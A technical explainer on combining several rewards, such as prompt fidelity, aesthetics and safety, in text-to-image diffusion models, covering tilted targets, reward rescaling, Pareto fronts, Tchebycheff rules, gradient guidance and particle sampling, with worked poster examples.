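# Combining several rewards in image diffusion models: at sampling time or by averaging fine-tuned weights

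## The task: one image generator, several rewards, and users who weigh them differently

A text-to-image generator turns a written prompt into a picture. Many are diffusion models, which start from random noise and clean it up step by step. After the main training, developers commonly adjust these models using rewards, which are functions that score a finished image, usually given its prompt. One reward may track how closely the picture follows the prompt and another how attractive people find it, and a generator that has to satisfy both needs a rule for trading one off against the other.

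Suppose two people give the same image generator the same prompt, asking for a jazz-night poster with a red double bass on the left, three lamps above it and the date in a corner. One manages the club and needs every item in its place. The other wants something to hang in a hallway and would gladly accept a missing lamp in exchange for better lighting. A pair of preference weights, non-negative numbers that sum to one, can express this difference. The manager might give 0.8 to prompt fidelity and 0.2 to beauty, and the other person might do the reverse.

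Training for aesthetics can weaken alignment with the prompt. *POET* (2025) describes a system that rewrites a user's prompt before the generator receives it. Adding an aesthetics reward to the rewriter's training raised its aesthetics result from 0.476 to 0.818 but cut its prompt alignment from 0.561 to 0.424, apparently because the new prompts added objects and ornament that crowded the main subject. The developers ended up with two rewriters, one for alignment and one for aesthetics. Training a separate rewriter for each preference is workable for two preferences, but less so for every weighting in between. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) argue that no single model can match everyone's preferences, and that fixing the trade-off before training leaves the choice to the engineers.

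### How a diffusion model makes an image

During training, a fixed procedure gradually adds random noise to real pictures until only noise remains, and a neural network learns to reverse the process. To generate an image, the sampler starts with pure noise. The network uses the noisy image and the prompt to estimate a slightly cleaner version, then repeats this step on the result, often a few dozen times.

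*DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023), an early paper on tuning image models with rewards, describes the standard diffusion process. Step t of the noising multiplies the current picture by √(1 − b_t), where b_t is a small preset number, and adds Gaussian noise of variance b_t. To reverse this, the network predicts the mean of a Gaussian distribution, and the sampler draws the next, less noisy picture from that distribution. Flow-matching models work similarly but add no fresh noise at each step. Their network outputs a velocity pointing toward the average of all the clean images consistent with the noisy one, and the sampler moves a short way along it (*Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, 2026).

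Because the starting noise is random, one prompt can yield many different pictures. The base model, which is the pre-trained model before any reward is applied, therefore defines a probability distribution over images, p_base(x). Drawing images from this distribution is easy, but, as *Diffusion Blend* (Cheng, Doudi and colleagues, 2025) points out, computing the probability of a particular image is hard. Much of the difficulty in steering these models comes from that asymmetry.

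### What the rewards measure

*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used reward that takes a prompt and an image and returns one number. Trained annotators ranked between four and nine images for each of 8,878 prompts, which gave 136,892 pairwise comparisons. The model was then trained to score the preferred image in each pair above the other. The loss for each pair is −log σ(f(better) − f(worse)), where f is the score and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred image's score rises relative to the other's.

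ImageReward serves here as the reward for prompt fidelity, although it is a general preference score in which the prompt counts for a good deal. Before ranking the pictures, annotators rated each one for visual quality and harmlessness as well as alignment with the prompt. The underlying preferences are not very firm, since two annotators agreed on the better image only about 65% of the time.

The LAION aesthetic predictor is simpler. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes a linear model that predicts how people would rate their liking for an image on a scale from 1 to 10. Its input is a numerical summary of the image from CLIP, an OpenAI model that maps pictures and texts into a common space. The predictor doesn't use the prompt, so a lovely picture of a mountain lake scores well even if the prompt asked for a double bass.

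Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, trace the ratings behind the predictor mainly to English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. They also ran the predictor on two large art collections. In the WikiArt collection, the median landscape scored 5.87 and the median abstract painting 4.94, and none of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6. Someone who wants abstract posters for their hallway would get little help from this reward, whatever its weight.

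Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, measured that gap. They collected about 70,000 ratings of some 5,000 generated images, with 15 people rating each image, and compared how existing rewards and individual people ordered the images. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.28 for ImageReward and 0.15 for the LAION predictor. Their own predictor, which uses information about the person, reached only 0.45. Preference weights can express how a user ranks the available rewards against each other, so they can't capture a taste that none of those rewards measures.

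ImageReward and the aesthetic score also overlap. *Seeing Through Preferences* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between them across images, so many images score well on both, and the choice of weights matters for the rest. Developers still use separate rewards for separate aims. The training recipe in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) includes a human-preference reward. Because that reward does not explicitly check the image against the prompt, the recipe combines it with a score for requested content, a score against unwanted additions and a penalty for known ways of gaming the rewards.

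### Reward fine-tuning, the KL penalty and the tilted target

Fine-tuning continues the training of an already trained model toward a new goal. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, an open image model, to raise its ImageReward scores. In each round, the model generates images, ImageReward scores each finished image, and an update to the model's parameters makes the denoising steps that led to high scores more likely. The updated model then generates the images for the next round.

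With nothing to hold it back, the model may go on raising the score while the images get worse by other measures, which is over-optimisation. The usual brake is a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the base model. The KL divergence of a new distribution q from p_base is the average, over images drawn from q, of log(q(x)/p_base(x)). It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Fine-tuning then looks for the q that maximises

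```
average of r(x) under q  −  alpha · KL(q ‖ p_base)
```

where alpha sets the strength of the penalty. The problem has an exact solution, the tilted target:

```
p_target(x) = p_base(x) · exp( r(x) / alpha ) / Z
```

Here Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof is short, and both Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, and *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) give it. Taking logarithms of the target shows that r(x) equals alpha times [log p_target(x) − log p_base(x) + log Z]. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

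```
alpha · log Z  −  alpha · KL(q ‖ p_target)
```

The first term does not depend on q, and the second is largest, at zero, exactly when q equals p_target.

So the optimal distribution is the base model's distribution reweighted by reward. An image that the base model would never produce still has zero probability, however high its reward. As *Noise Hypernetworks* (2025) notes, a very large alpha recovers the base model, while an alpha near zero concentrates the probability on the highest-reward images.

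Fine-tuning reaches this target only approximately. The KL divergence between the original and tuned models' distributions of finished images cannot be computed directly, so Fan and colleagues penalise the sum of the divergences at each denoising step, which is at least as large. *Adjoint Matching* (2024) shows that simply adding such a penalty leaves a bias. Roughly, the exact target requires the tuned model both to change what it does with a given starting noise and to favour starting noises that lead to better images, but the model can only do the first.

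### Two rewards in one target

Write r1 for prompt fidelity, r2 for beauty, and w1 and w2 for a user's preference weights. The simplest way to merge the rewards is the weighted sum w1·r1 + w2·r2, which assumes that someone has already put the two scores on a comparable scale. Inserting it into the tilted target gives the factor

```
exp( (w1·r1 + w2·r2) / alpha )  =  exp( w1·r1 / alpha ) · exp( w2·r2 / alpha )
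```

Each factor on the right is a potential, a positive number that weights an image up or down according to one reward. Multiplying potentials is equivalent to adding rewards.

This example compares three candidate posters that the base model would produce equally often. Their scores are made-up numbers between 0 and 1, the club manager's weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and alpha is 0.25.

| Poster | r1 | r2 | Potential from r1 | Potential from r2 | Product | Share of the target |
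|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact but plain | 1.0 | 0.0 | 24.5 | 1.0 | 24.5 | 65% |
| Decent on both | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.8 | 1.6 | 11.0 | 29% |
| Beautiful, lamps missing | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 6% |

For the hallway, the first and last posters swap shares. With equal weights, the middle poster has the largest share, 43%. Raising alpha, the strength of the penalty, to 1 changes the manager's shares to 42%, 35% and 23%, which are closer to the base model's. Users may also prefer different values of alpha, and Cheng and colleagues let them choose it along with the weights.

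The same product can also be built from two specialists, copies of the base model that are each fine-tuned on one reward. Suppose each specialist matches its own tilted target exactly. Raising the first specialist's distribution to the power w1 and the second's to the power w2, multiplying them, and renormalising then gives exactly the target for the weighted sum, because the weights sum to one and the base model's distribution therefore keeps an exponent of one. Statisticians call this weighted product a logarithmic opinion pool, and *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) treats tilted distributions in these terms. This equivalence gives some reason to hope that specialists trained separately can serve users whose weights nobody knew at training time.

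The identity holds for finished images, but a sampler has to act on unfinished ones. At a noisy intermediate stage, the correct factor is the average of exp(r/alpha) over all the clean images the picture might still become. Lu observes that practical guidance methods differ only in how they approximate the resulting correction. An average of products generally doesn't equal the product of the averages. Suppose, with equal weights and alpha at 0.25, that a half-formed poster is equally likely to turn out exact but plain or beautiful but wrong. Its correct factor is 7.4, but averaging each reward's potential separately and then multiplying gives 17.6. A second half-formed poster, certain to come out decent on both rewards, has a factor of 11.0 by either method, so multiplying the separate averages wrongly ranks the first poster above the second.

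*A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) sorts existing work into fine-tuning and steering during sampling, both aimed at the tilted target. The methods for several rewards can also be seen as different ways to approximate the tilted target for the weighted sum, although not all of their inventors started from that idea. Rame and colleagues, for instance, justify averaging the parameters of specialist models by the set of trade-offs it reaches.

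### The Pareto front

Judging a set of trade-offs requires a definition of "better" that does not depend on one user's weights. *ParetoSlider* (Golan, Finkelson and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual one, in which one model dominates another if its average score is at least as high on every reward and strictly higher on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of models that no other model dominates. The five models below are invented examples.

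| Model | Prompt fidelity | Beauty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | on the front |
| B | 0.75 | 0.60 | on the front |
| C | 0.60 | 0.55 | dominated by B |
| D | 0.40 | 0.85 | on the front |
| E | 0.35 | 0.70 | dominated by D |

A user who cares only about these two scores has no reason to pick C or E. The choice among A, B and D depends on the weights. Under a weighted sum, A scores highest when the weight on prompt fidelity is above about 0.67, B when it is between about 0.42 and 0.67, and D when it is lower, so A is the choice for the club manager and D for the hallway. A model on the front can still be worse for some users than a dominated one. At a fidelity weight of 0.3, the dominated model C beats A, though D beats both.

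A front also depends on which models are on the list. A sixth model scoring 0.80 and 0.65 would remove B from the front. Rame and colleagues similarly note that the true front for real systems is unknown and could move with better data or a better training algorithm, so they compare methods with the rest of the training procedure held constant. The front does not reflect anything the rewards fail to measure, including over-optimisation.

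### Where the rewards can be combined

Four places are open to someone who wants to serve both poster users.

- In the sampler. The base model stays as it is, and the rewards act while the image forms, either by pushing each denoising step toward higher reward (reward guidance) or by copying promising candidates and dropping the rest (particle sampling). The preference weights come in only when a user asks for an image.

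- In the specialists' parameters. A developer fine-tunes one copy of the base model per reward and then builds a single model whose parameters are the average of theirs, weighted by the user's preferences. This is weight averaging, the "rewarded soup" of Rame and colleagues.

- In the specialists' predictions. The specialists remain separate models and all run on the same noisy image, and the sampler averages their outputs at every denoising step. Cheng and colleagues derive this prediction averaging from an approximation to the tilted target.

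- In training. A developer can fix the weights first and tune one model on the weighted sum, which Golan and colleagues call early scalarization and which settles the trade-off for good. Alternatively, the model can take the preference weights as an additional input and learn during training how its images should change with them.

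## Putting the rewards on one scale and choosing how to combine them

Preference weights work as a user expects only if a point on one reward is worth about as much as a point on another, but reward models use different scales. ImageReward's scores can be negative, the LAION predictor works on a scale from 1 to 10, and VILA, another aesthetic predictor, returns numbers between 0 and 1. These differences carry over to whichever method a developer uses, so the first step is to put the rewards on a common scale.

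### Equal weights, unequal influence

Suppose a model makes several posters for one prompt. Their prompt-fidelity scores have a standard deviation of 2 and their beauty scores one of 0.5. With weights of 50:50, a typical difference in fidelity moves the weighted sum by 1, and a typical difference in beauty moves it by 0.25. Golan and colleagues prove the general rule for training methods that add the rewards first and standardise the total afterwards. If z1 and z2 are the two rewards in units of their own standard deviations above the mean, the standardised total is

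```
( w1·sigma1·z1  +  w2·sigma2·z2 ) / s
```

where s is the standard deviation of the weighted sum. The effective ratio is therefore (w1·sigma1)/(w2·sigma2), which here is 4:1. A user who really wants an even split would have to ask for 20:80.

Standardising the total does not change the ratio between its two terms, because it divides both by the same standard deviation, s. A reward with a large scale can also determine s almost alone. In a worked example in *CorrGRPO* (2026), one such reward accounts for about 91% of the variance of the sum.

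The tilted target has the same problem. With alpha at 1 and equal weights, scoring one standard deviation above average on fidelity multiplies an image's probability by 2.72, while scoring one standard deviation above average on beauty multiplies it by only 1.28. The problem also affects how specialists are trained. Doubling a reward has the same effect on the target as halving alpha, so the specialist for the reward with the larger spread ends up further from the base model.

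The relevant spread of a reward is how much its scores vary among images for the same prompt. A reward that scores every landscape high and every poster low varies widely overall but does not help choose between two posters. A developer can measure this spread before any training by generating a batch of images per prompt from the base model and scoring them.

### Ways of rescaling, and what they lose

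The simplest remedy is a fixed formula for each reward. Cheng and colleagues leave ImageReward unchanged, replace a VILA score r with 4r − 2, and subtract 19 from PickScore, a model of human preference. Multiplying VILA by 4 quadruples its influence, whereas subtracting 19 brings PickScore's numbers near the others without changing its influence, because a constant cancels when the tilted target is renormalised. Fixed formulas are easy to reproduce, but they don't adapt when the spread of scores changes during training or when the base model changes. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) combines the preference score HPS-v2.1 with a CLIP score at 1:1 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 but at 0.7:1.4 for the larger FLUX.1 Dev.

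Standardising adapts to each reward's scale automatically. For each reward, the training program subtracts the mean across the images made for one prompt and divides by their standard deviation. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows for language models that the program has to do this before adding the rewards. Take two yes-or-no rewards and two outputs, one of which fails both tests. Adding first and standardising afterwards gives scores of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the other output passes one test or both. Standardising each reward separately gives −1.41 and 1.41 when it passes both, so the better result earns a stronger signal. Over five training runs of a small model that learned to call software tools, separate standardisation raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%.

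Standardising a reward within each prompt discards the size of the differences between images. If all the posters for one prompt have beauty scores between 5.50 and 5.53, dividing by their tiny standard deviation makes these differences count as much as the gap between a fine picture and an ugly one for another prompt. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, show that standardising effectively changes a reward's weight on each prompt from w to w divided by the reward's standard deviation on that prompt.

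A common compromise is to subtract each prompt's mean reward but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. According to *CANDOR* (2026), the code for Flow-GRPO, a method for training flow-matching models on rewards, does this. A reward then has little influence on prompts where it hardly varies. But the compromise may also hurt performance. In a two-reward language-model test by Olaleye and colleagues, a method with batch-wide scaling did worse than one with per-prompt scaling, and a control with three runs weakly suggests that the scaling caused the difference.

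Standardising also doesn't remove the correlation between rewards. ImageReward and the aesthetic score have a correlation of 0.68, so with equal weights, about 40% of the variance of their standardised sum comes from their covariance, and a generally pleasing image gets credit twice. Olaleye and colleagues tried to correct this by whitening, which makes the standardised scores uncorrelated before they are weighted. But with two rewards weighted a and b, whitening turns the smaller weight negative whenever the correlation exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²).

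For the club manager's weights of 0.8 and 0.2, that threshold is a correlation of 0.47. At 0.68, the effective weights would be 0.92 on fidelity and −0.14 on beauty, so training would reward uglier posters. Olaleye and colleagues saw such a reversal in a mathematics task, where the reward for correct formatting fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training. Dropping one of two near-duplicate rewards looks safer than whitening them.

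In reward guidance, the sampler uses each reward's gradient, the direction in which a small change to the noisy image raises the score fastest. For their guidance baseline, Cheng and colleagues divide each gradient by its own length before applying the weights, so that a reward's scale doesn't affect its influence on the image. This also removes useful information, because a reward near its maximum has a short gradient, but after normalisation it changes the image as much as a reward far from its maximum, given equal weights. The combined direction is also no longer the gradient of any fixed weighted sum of the rewards, so the user's tilted target no longer describes exactly what the sampler is aiming for.

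Lee, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, replace raw scores with win rates. They generate N images per prompt from the base model, usually 16, and give image i the score

```
average over the other images j of  σ( r_i − r_j )
```

where σ is the sigmoid function. The result estimates how often the image would beat one from the base model, and it always lies between 0 and 1. The price is compression at the top. A lead of 4 points gives a win rate of 0.982 and a lead of 6 gives 0.998, so large improvements hardly register. The formula also assumes that score differences translate into preferences through the sigmoid, as ImageReward's training loss does. Raw VILA scores differ by at most 1, so their win rates could never leave the range from 0.27 to 0.73.

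Rescaling the rewards does not determine how much each one should matter. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) points out that normalised rewards can still pull a model's parameters in conflicting directions.

### Sum, product or minimum

Once the scales are comparable, the developer has to choose a rule for combining the scores. For example, suppose the base model produces three images equally often, with scores of (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). Setting alpha and both weights to 1 keeps the arithmetic simple and gives the same target as setting all three to 0.5.

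| Rule | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | Balanced image's share of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the potentials | 7.39 | 7.39 | 7.39 | 33% |
| Add the potentials | 8.39 | 5.44 | 8.39 | 24% |
| Multiply the raw scores | 0 | 1 | 0 | 58% |
| Take the lower score | 0 | 1 | 0 | 58% |

For the last two rules, the share comes from treating the combined score as a single reward and applying exp(r/alpha) to it.

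Multiplying potentials is equivalent to taking the weighted sum of the rewards. All three images have a sum of 2, so each gets e², or about 7.39. A balanced image scores the same as an extreme one if their totals are equal.

Adding potentials favours images that score high on one reward and low on the other, because the exponential gets steeper as the reward rises. Raising one reward from 1 to 2 adds more to the sum than lowering the other from 1 to 0 takes away. The resulting distribution is exactly a mixture of the two specialists' tilted targets, so a sampler could reproduce it by picking one specialist at random for each image, with suitable probabilities. That might suit someone who wants a varied gallery to choose from, but someone who prints the first poster gets one that neglects either the prompt or the lighting.

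Multiplying the raw scores and taking the lower one both favour the balanced image, but both depend on where zero lies. Cheng and colleagues' untuned base model averages −0.22 on ImageReward and −0.14 on rescaled VILA. An image with those scores has a product of 0.03 and would beat an image scoring 0.41 and −0.17, whose product is −0.07. Raw products therefore need scores that can't go below zero. Taking the minimum works with negative scores, but shifting one reward by a constant can change which score is lower. Subtracting 19 from PickScore could change every decision here, although it wouldn't change how a weighted sum ranks the images.

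### What a weighted sum can and cannot reach

If all the weights are positive, the model that maximises the weighted sum of rewards is always on the Pareto front, because any model that was at least as good on every reward and better on one would have a higher sum. Golan and colleagues add that a zero weight weakens this guarantee. No other model can then be better on every reward at once, but one may be better on the zero-weight reward without being worse on the others.

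The reverse isn't guaranteed, since some points on the front may not maximise any weighted sum. These invented models, compared at equal weights, give an example.

| Model | Fidelity | Beauty | Weighted sum | Largest weighted shortfall from (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Balanced | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Beautiful | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Neither of the other models dominates the balanced one. But its weighted sum is 0.4 whatever the weights, while the extreme model that the weights favour always reaches at least 0.5, so no choice of weights selects the balanced model. The straight line between the two extremes passes through (0.5, 0.5), and the balanced model sits in a dent below it. *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) gives the geometric reason. Points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line,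 and any such line through a point in the dent has part of the front beyond it, where the weighted sum is higher.

The Tchebycheff rule can select the balanced model. It multiplies each reward's shortfall from an ideal point, here (1, 1), by that reward's weight, then picks the model whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With equal weights, the balanced model's largest weighted shortfall is 0.30, against 0.50 for the extremes. The rule selects the balanced model for any fidelity weight between 0.375 and 0.625. Outside that range it picks an extreme, so the club manager, whose fidelity weight is 0.8, still gets the faithful model.

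*Diffusion Tree Sampling for Inference Time Adaptation of Crystal Generative Models* (2026) places the weighted sum and Tchebycheff in one family of rules. The weighted sum adds up the weighted shortfalls, and Tchebycheff counts only the largest. An intermediate rule, which squares the weighted shortfalls, adds them and takes the square root, already ranks the balanced model first, with a combined shortfall of 0.42 against 0.50.

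Because image generators are random, choosing between models at random can fill a dent in the front of average scores. Tossing a fair coin between the faithful and beautiful models gives average scores of 0.5 and 0.5, better than the balanced model on both. If every such mixture is available, the front has no dents, though it can have straight edges. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) illustrates the remaining difficulty with weighted sums, which can score all the trade-offs along a straight edge equally, while Tchebycheff can single out each one. The better averages also don't help a buyer who wants a balanced poster, because the coin toss never produces one.

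A KL penalty reduces the problem. If the three rows are single images that the base model produces equally often, then with equal weights and alpha at 0.25, the tilted target for the weighted sum still gives the balanced image a 25% share. With alpha at 0.05, that share falls to 6%.

The Tchebycheff rule requires an ideal point, but many rewards have no natural maximum. It also counts only the largest weighted shortfall. At equal weights, a model scoring 0.4 and 0.7 therefore ties with the balanced model, both with a shortfall of 0.30, even though the first is more beautiful and no less faithful. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) notes that the rule guarantees a Pareto-optimal result when its solution is unique, but that its abrupt switches between rewards slow gradient-based training.

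A smooth version of the maximum also gives the other rewards a little weight. *Learning Where to Steer* (2026) shows that it differs from the true maximum by at most the smoothing strength times the natural logarithm of the number of rewards. With two rewards and a strength of 0.1, the difference is at most 0.07.

The evidence on whether Tchebycheff helps is mixed. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that take preference weights as input, reports that smooth Tchebycheff with a running estimate of the ideal point was the most robust rule on strongly dented fronts. *Learning Where to Steer* compared four rules and found that they all produced fronts of the same quality. When Golan and colleagues trained an image model with the smooth rule, the model collapsed toward one reward. A weighted sum is the sensible default, and Tchebycheff is worth trying when small changes in the weights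 make the results jump from one extreme to the other.

### When one reward is a hard requirement

None of these rules suits a requirement such as safety without adjustment. Suppose an unsafe but beautiful image scores 0 for safety and 1 for beauty, and a safe but dull one scores 1 and 0. Under a weighted sum, a user who gives beauty a weight of 0.6 and safety 0.4 gets the unsafe image. Adding potentials doesn't prevent this either. Multiplying the raw scores or taking the lower one gives both images 0, so they tie, even though the unsafe image should be rejected.

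A potential that is 1 for a safe image and 0 for an unsafe one provides a veto. Multiplying the other potentials by it gives an unsafe image zero probability, however beautiful it is, while a safe but dull image can still be sampled. The user's weights then apply only to the remaining rewards. The veto is only as reliable as the safety classifier, and if every candidate fails, the sampler has none left.

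Training methods can't easily use a zero potential, because it corresponds to a reward of minus infinity. Liu and colleagues describe an alternative in which one reward counts only if another reaches a threshold. For safety, that would mean

```
beauty reward = r2   if the safety score is at least t
              = 0    otherwise
```

This works as intended only if passing images can't score below zero. With a reward like ImageReward, which can be negative, a safe image scoring −0.22 would rank below an unsafe image scoring 0, unless the safety reward made up the difference. Shifting the scores upward first prevents this.

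Liu and colleagues tested the idea on a 7-billion-parameter language model with one reward for correct mathematical answers and another for short ones. Shortness was much easier to learn. Cutting the weight of the shortness reward from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed how often the model exceeded the length limit, even when the rewards were standardised separately. Rewarding shortness only when the answer was correct made the model give correctness more priority. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

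The threshold should apply to the raw safety score. A standardised score only measures an image relative to others in its group, so if every image for a prompt is unsafe, the least unsafe one still scores above average.

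## Combining rewards while the image is being sampled

After rescaling the rewards and choosing a rule for combining them, a developer can apply them in the sampler without training anything. But ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor score finished pictures, and here they have to guide the sampler while the poster is still mostly noise.

### Scoring an unfinished picture

The usual shortcut is to guess the finished picture and score the guess. The network already estimates how much of the noisy image is noise, so the sampler can subtract that estimate. Singh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *CoDe*, give the standard formula. Let a_t be the product of the factors (1 − b) over all the noising steps up to t. The noisy image x_t is then √a_t times the clean image plus √(1 − a_t) times standard Gaussian noise. If e_t is the network's estimate of that noise, the predicted clean image is

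```
x0_hat  =  ( x_t  −  √(1 − a_t) · e_t )  /  √a_t
```

This prediction is the average of all the clean images that x_t might still become, so it is blurry even though each of those images is sharp. It is poor at the start of sampling and becomes good near the end, when few possibilities remain.

The half-formed poster from the earlier example could turn out either exact but plain or beautiful but wrong, and its correct factor was 7.4. Its predicted clean image is something like a double exposure of the two posters, which a reward model might score at 0.2 for fidelity and 0.2 for beauty. The sampler would then compute a factor of exp(0.2/0.25), or 2.2, which is less than a third of the correct one. Every method in this section that scores the predicted image has some version of this error.

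### Pushing each step with gradients

Reward guidance shifts m_t, the mean of the Gaussian from which the base model draws the next image. Write v_t for the variance of that Gaussian. Near the current image, the combined reward is roughly a straight slope. Multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a slope gives another Gaussian with the same variance, whose mean has moved by the variance times the slope. For two rewards the new mean is

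```
m_t  +  ( v_t / alpha ) · [ w1 · ∇r1(x0_hat)  +  w2 · ∇r2(x0_hat) ]
```

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the noisy image x_t.

Suppose an image consisted of only two numbers, the fidelity gradient was (1, −0.5), the beauty gradient was (−0.5, 1), v_t was 0.05, and alpha was 0.25. The manager's weights would move the mean by (0.14, −0.04), and the hallway buyer's would move it by (−0.04, 0.14). Equal weights would move it by only (0.05, 0.05), because the two gradients partly cancel.

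The gradient has to pass back through the reward model, the decoder that turns the diffusion model's compressed representation into pixels, and the denoising network. Singh and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of memory. It also rules out any reward without a usable derivative, such as the size of a JPEG file or a score from an outside service that returns only a number.

Guidance can also raise a score in unwanted ways. *Are we really tilting?* (2026) applied it to FLUX.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter image model. With a reward for brightness in one region, plain guidance brightened the region by removing a welder. With a reward for blueness, it produced a flat blue image without the artist and candles from the prompt. A modified version, which the paper calls reward damping, kept the welder, the artist and the warm candlelight.

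A second reward for prompt fidelity should counter some of this damage, but only the damage that lowers its score. When ImageReward was the target in the same experiments, plain guidance raised its score but did not produce the split diorama the prompt asked for. *A Mean-Field Framework for Inference-Time Distributional Control of Diffusion Models* notes that adding a reward gradient often works but guarantees little about the resulting distribution.

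More recent work on single rewards is more encouraging. *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (November 2026) used PickScore to steer Stable Diffusion 3 during sampling. This raised PickScore more than generating ten images and keeping the best one. The preference score HPSv2 and two measures of prompt alignment also improved, although they weren't used for steering. A combined reward may behave differently, since the sampler can exploit weaknesses in either part.

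### Choosing among copies

CoDe needs no gradients. The sampler takes one noisy image, makes N independent continuations of B denoising steps each, and predicts the clean image for each continuation. It keeps the continuation whose predicted image has the highest reward, then repeats the process from there until the image is finished. If B covers the whole denoising process, this is best-of-N sampling, which generates N complete images and keeps the best. CoDe becomes SVDD when B is 1.

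With 50 steps, blocks of 10 and eight continuations, the sampler chooses five times and runs about 400 denoising steps and 40 reward queries (evaluations of a reward on an image) per reward. Best-of-8 runs the same 400 steps with only 8 queries per reward, but it chooses once, after all the images are finished. The extra choices matter most when the base model rarely produces good images. Singh and colleagues tested this on a toy distribution with three clusters of points, placing the reward's peak well outside all of them. CoDe reached the highest reward for the least movement away from the base distribution, with far fewer samples than best-of-N.

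The image experiments used one reward at a time, such as style, compressibility or aesthetics. The method is easy to extend to several rewards because it only needs a ranking of the possible continuations. A developer can rank them by a weighted sum, by the lower of two scores or by Tchebycheff's rule, and can disqualify unsafe ones. The safety check should probably wait until the later blocks, since a classifier may misjudge a blurry image.

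CoDe's weakness is that it always keeps only the highest-scoring candidate. Suppose four candidates have rescaled scores for fidelity and beauty of (2, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2) and (1.5, 1). Under a weighted sum, CoDe keeps the last one whenever the fidelity weight is between 0.40 and 0.67. Above that range it keeps the first, as it does for the club manager, and below it the third. It discards the other candidates even if their scores were only slightly lower and all the scores came from a blurry prediction. CoDe also has no alpha to set, so the developer controls the strength of the reward indirectly, through the number of continuations and the length of the blocks.

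### Particle sampling, with one step worked by hand

Particle sampling selects candidates at random instead of always keeping the best one. The sampler denoises several candidates, called particles, in parallel. From time to time it draws a new set from the current one, with replacement, picking each particle with probability proportional to its weight. Particles with high weights tend to be copied several times, while those with low weights tend to disappear but can survive.

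The weights come from potentials. Singhal and colleagues build their method, Feynman-Kac steering, on a general theory of interacting particles in which each step contributes a positive factor. The developer can choose these factors freely as long as their product for a finished image equals exp(r/alpha), up to a constant. One choice rewards a particle for improving:

```
factor at each step  =  exp( [ r(new prediction) − r(old prediction) ] / alpha )
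```

Here r is the weighted sum of the rewards. If each particle also starts with a weight of exp(r/alpha) for its first prediction, the intermediate terms cancel, and the product of the weights is exp(r/alpha) for the finished image. The early predictions then affect which particles survive but not the target distribution. As the number of particles grows, the distribution of the outputs approaches this tilted target.

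With equal preference weights, the four candidates above have weighted sums of 1, 1, 1 and 1.25. If the sampler is weighing them for the first time, the potentials exp(r/alpha) give these chances of selection.

| Particle | Weighted sum | Share at alpha 0.5 | Expected copies | Share at alpha 0.1 | Expected copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1.00 | 21.5% | 0.86 | 6.6% | 0.26 |
| (1, 1) | 1.00 | 21.5% | 0.86 | 6.6% | 0.26 |
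| (0, 2) | 1.00 | 21.5% | 0.86 | 6.6% | 0.26 |
| (1.5, 1) | 1.25 | 35.5% | 1.42 | 80.2% | 3.21 |

The effective sample size measures how evenly the weight is spread across the particles. It is one divided by the sum of the squared shares, so it equals 4 when all four particles have equal weight and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. Here it is 3.8 at alpha 0.5 and 1.5 at alpha 0.1.

Many samplers redraw only when this number falls below a threshold, because every draw loses some variety by chance. With a threshold of 2, half the number of particles, the sampler would redraw at alpha 0.1 but not at 0.5. At alpha 0.1, there is a 41% chance that all four new particles are copies of the last one. With the manager's weights and the same alpha, the exact but plain (2, 0) would get 88% of the weight and (1.5, 1) nearly all the rest.

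Copies of a particle diverge only if the sampler adds fresh noise at each step. The standard sampler for a flow-matching model adds none, so the copies would stay identical and the developer has to switch to a version that does. The final images from a single run also tend to look alike, because they come from some of the same earlier particles. Someone who wants a varied set of posters would do better to start several runs from different noise.

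### DAS: gradients and particles together

Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization*, combine particles with gradient guidance in a sampler they call DAS. The gradients move the particles toward higher reward, and the weights correct for the errors in the guidance. Write p for the probability that the base model would make a particular step and q for the probability that the guided sampler would make it. The weight of a particle after the step is

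```
( p / q ) · exp( [ λ_new · r(new prediction)  −  λ_old · r(old prediction) ] / alpha )
```

The ratio p/q lowers the weight of a particle that guidance has moved to a region the base model would rarely sample. The particle survives only if its reward has risen enough to offset this.

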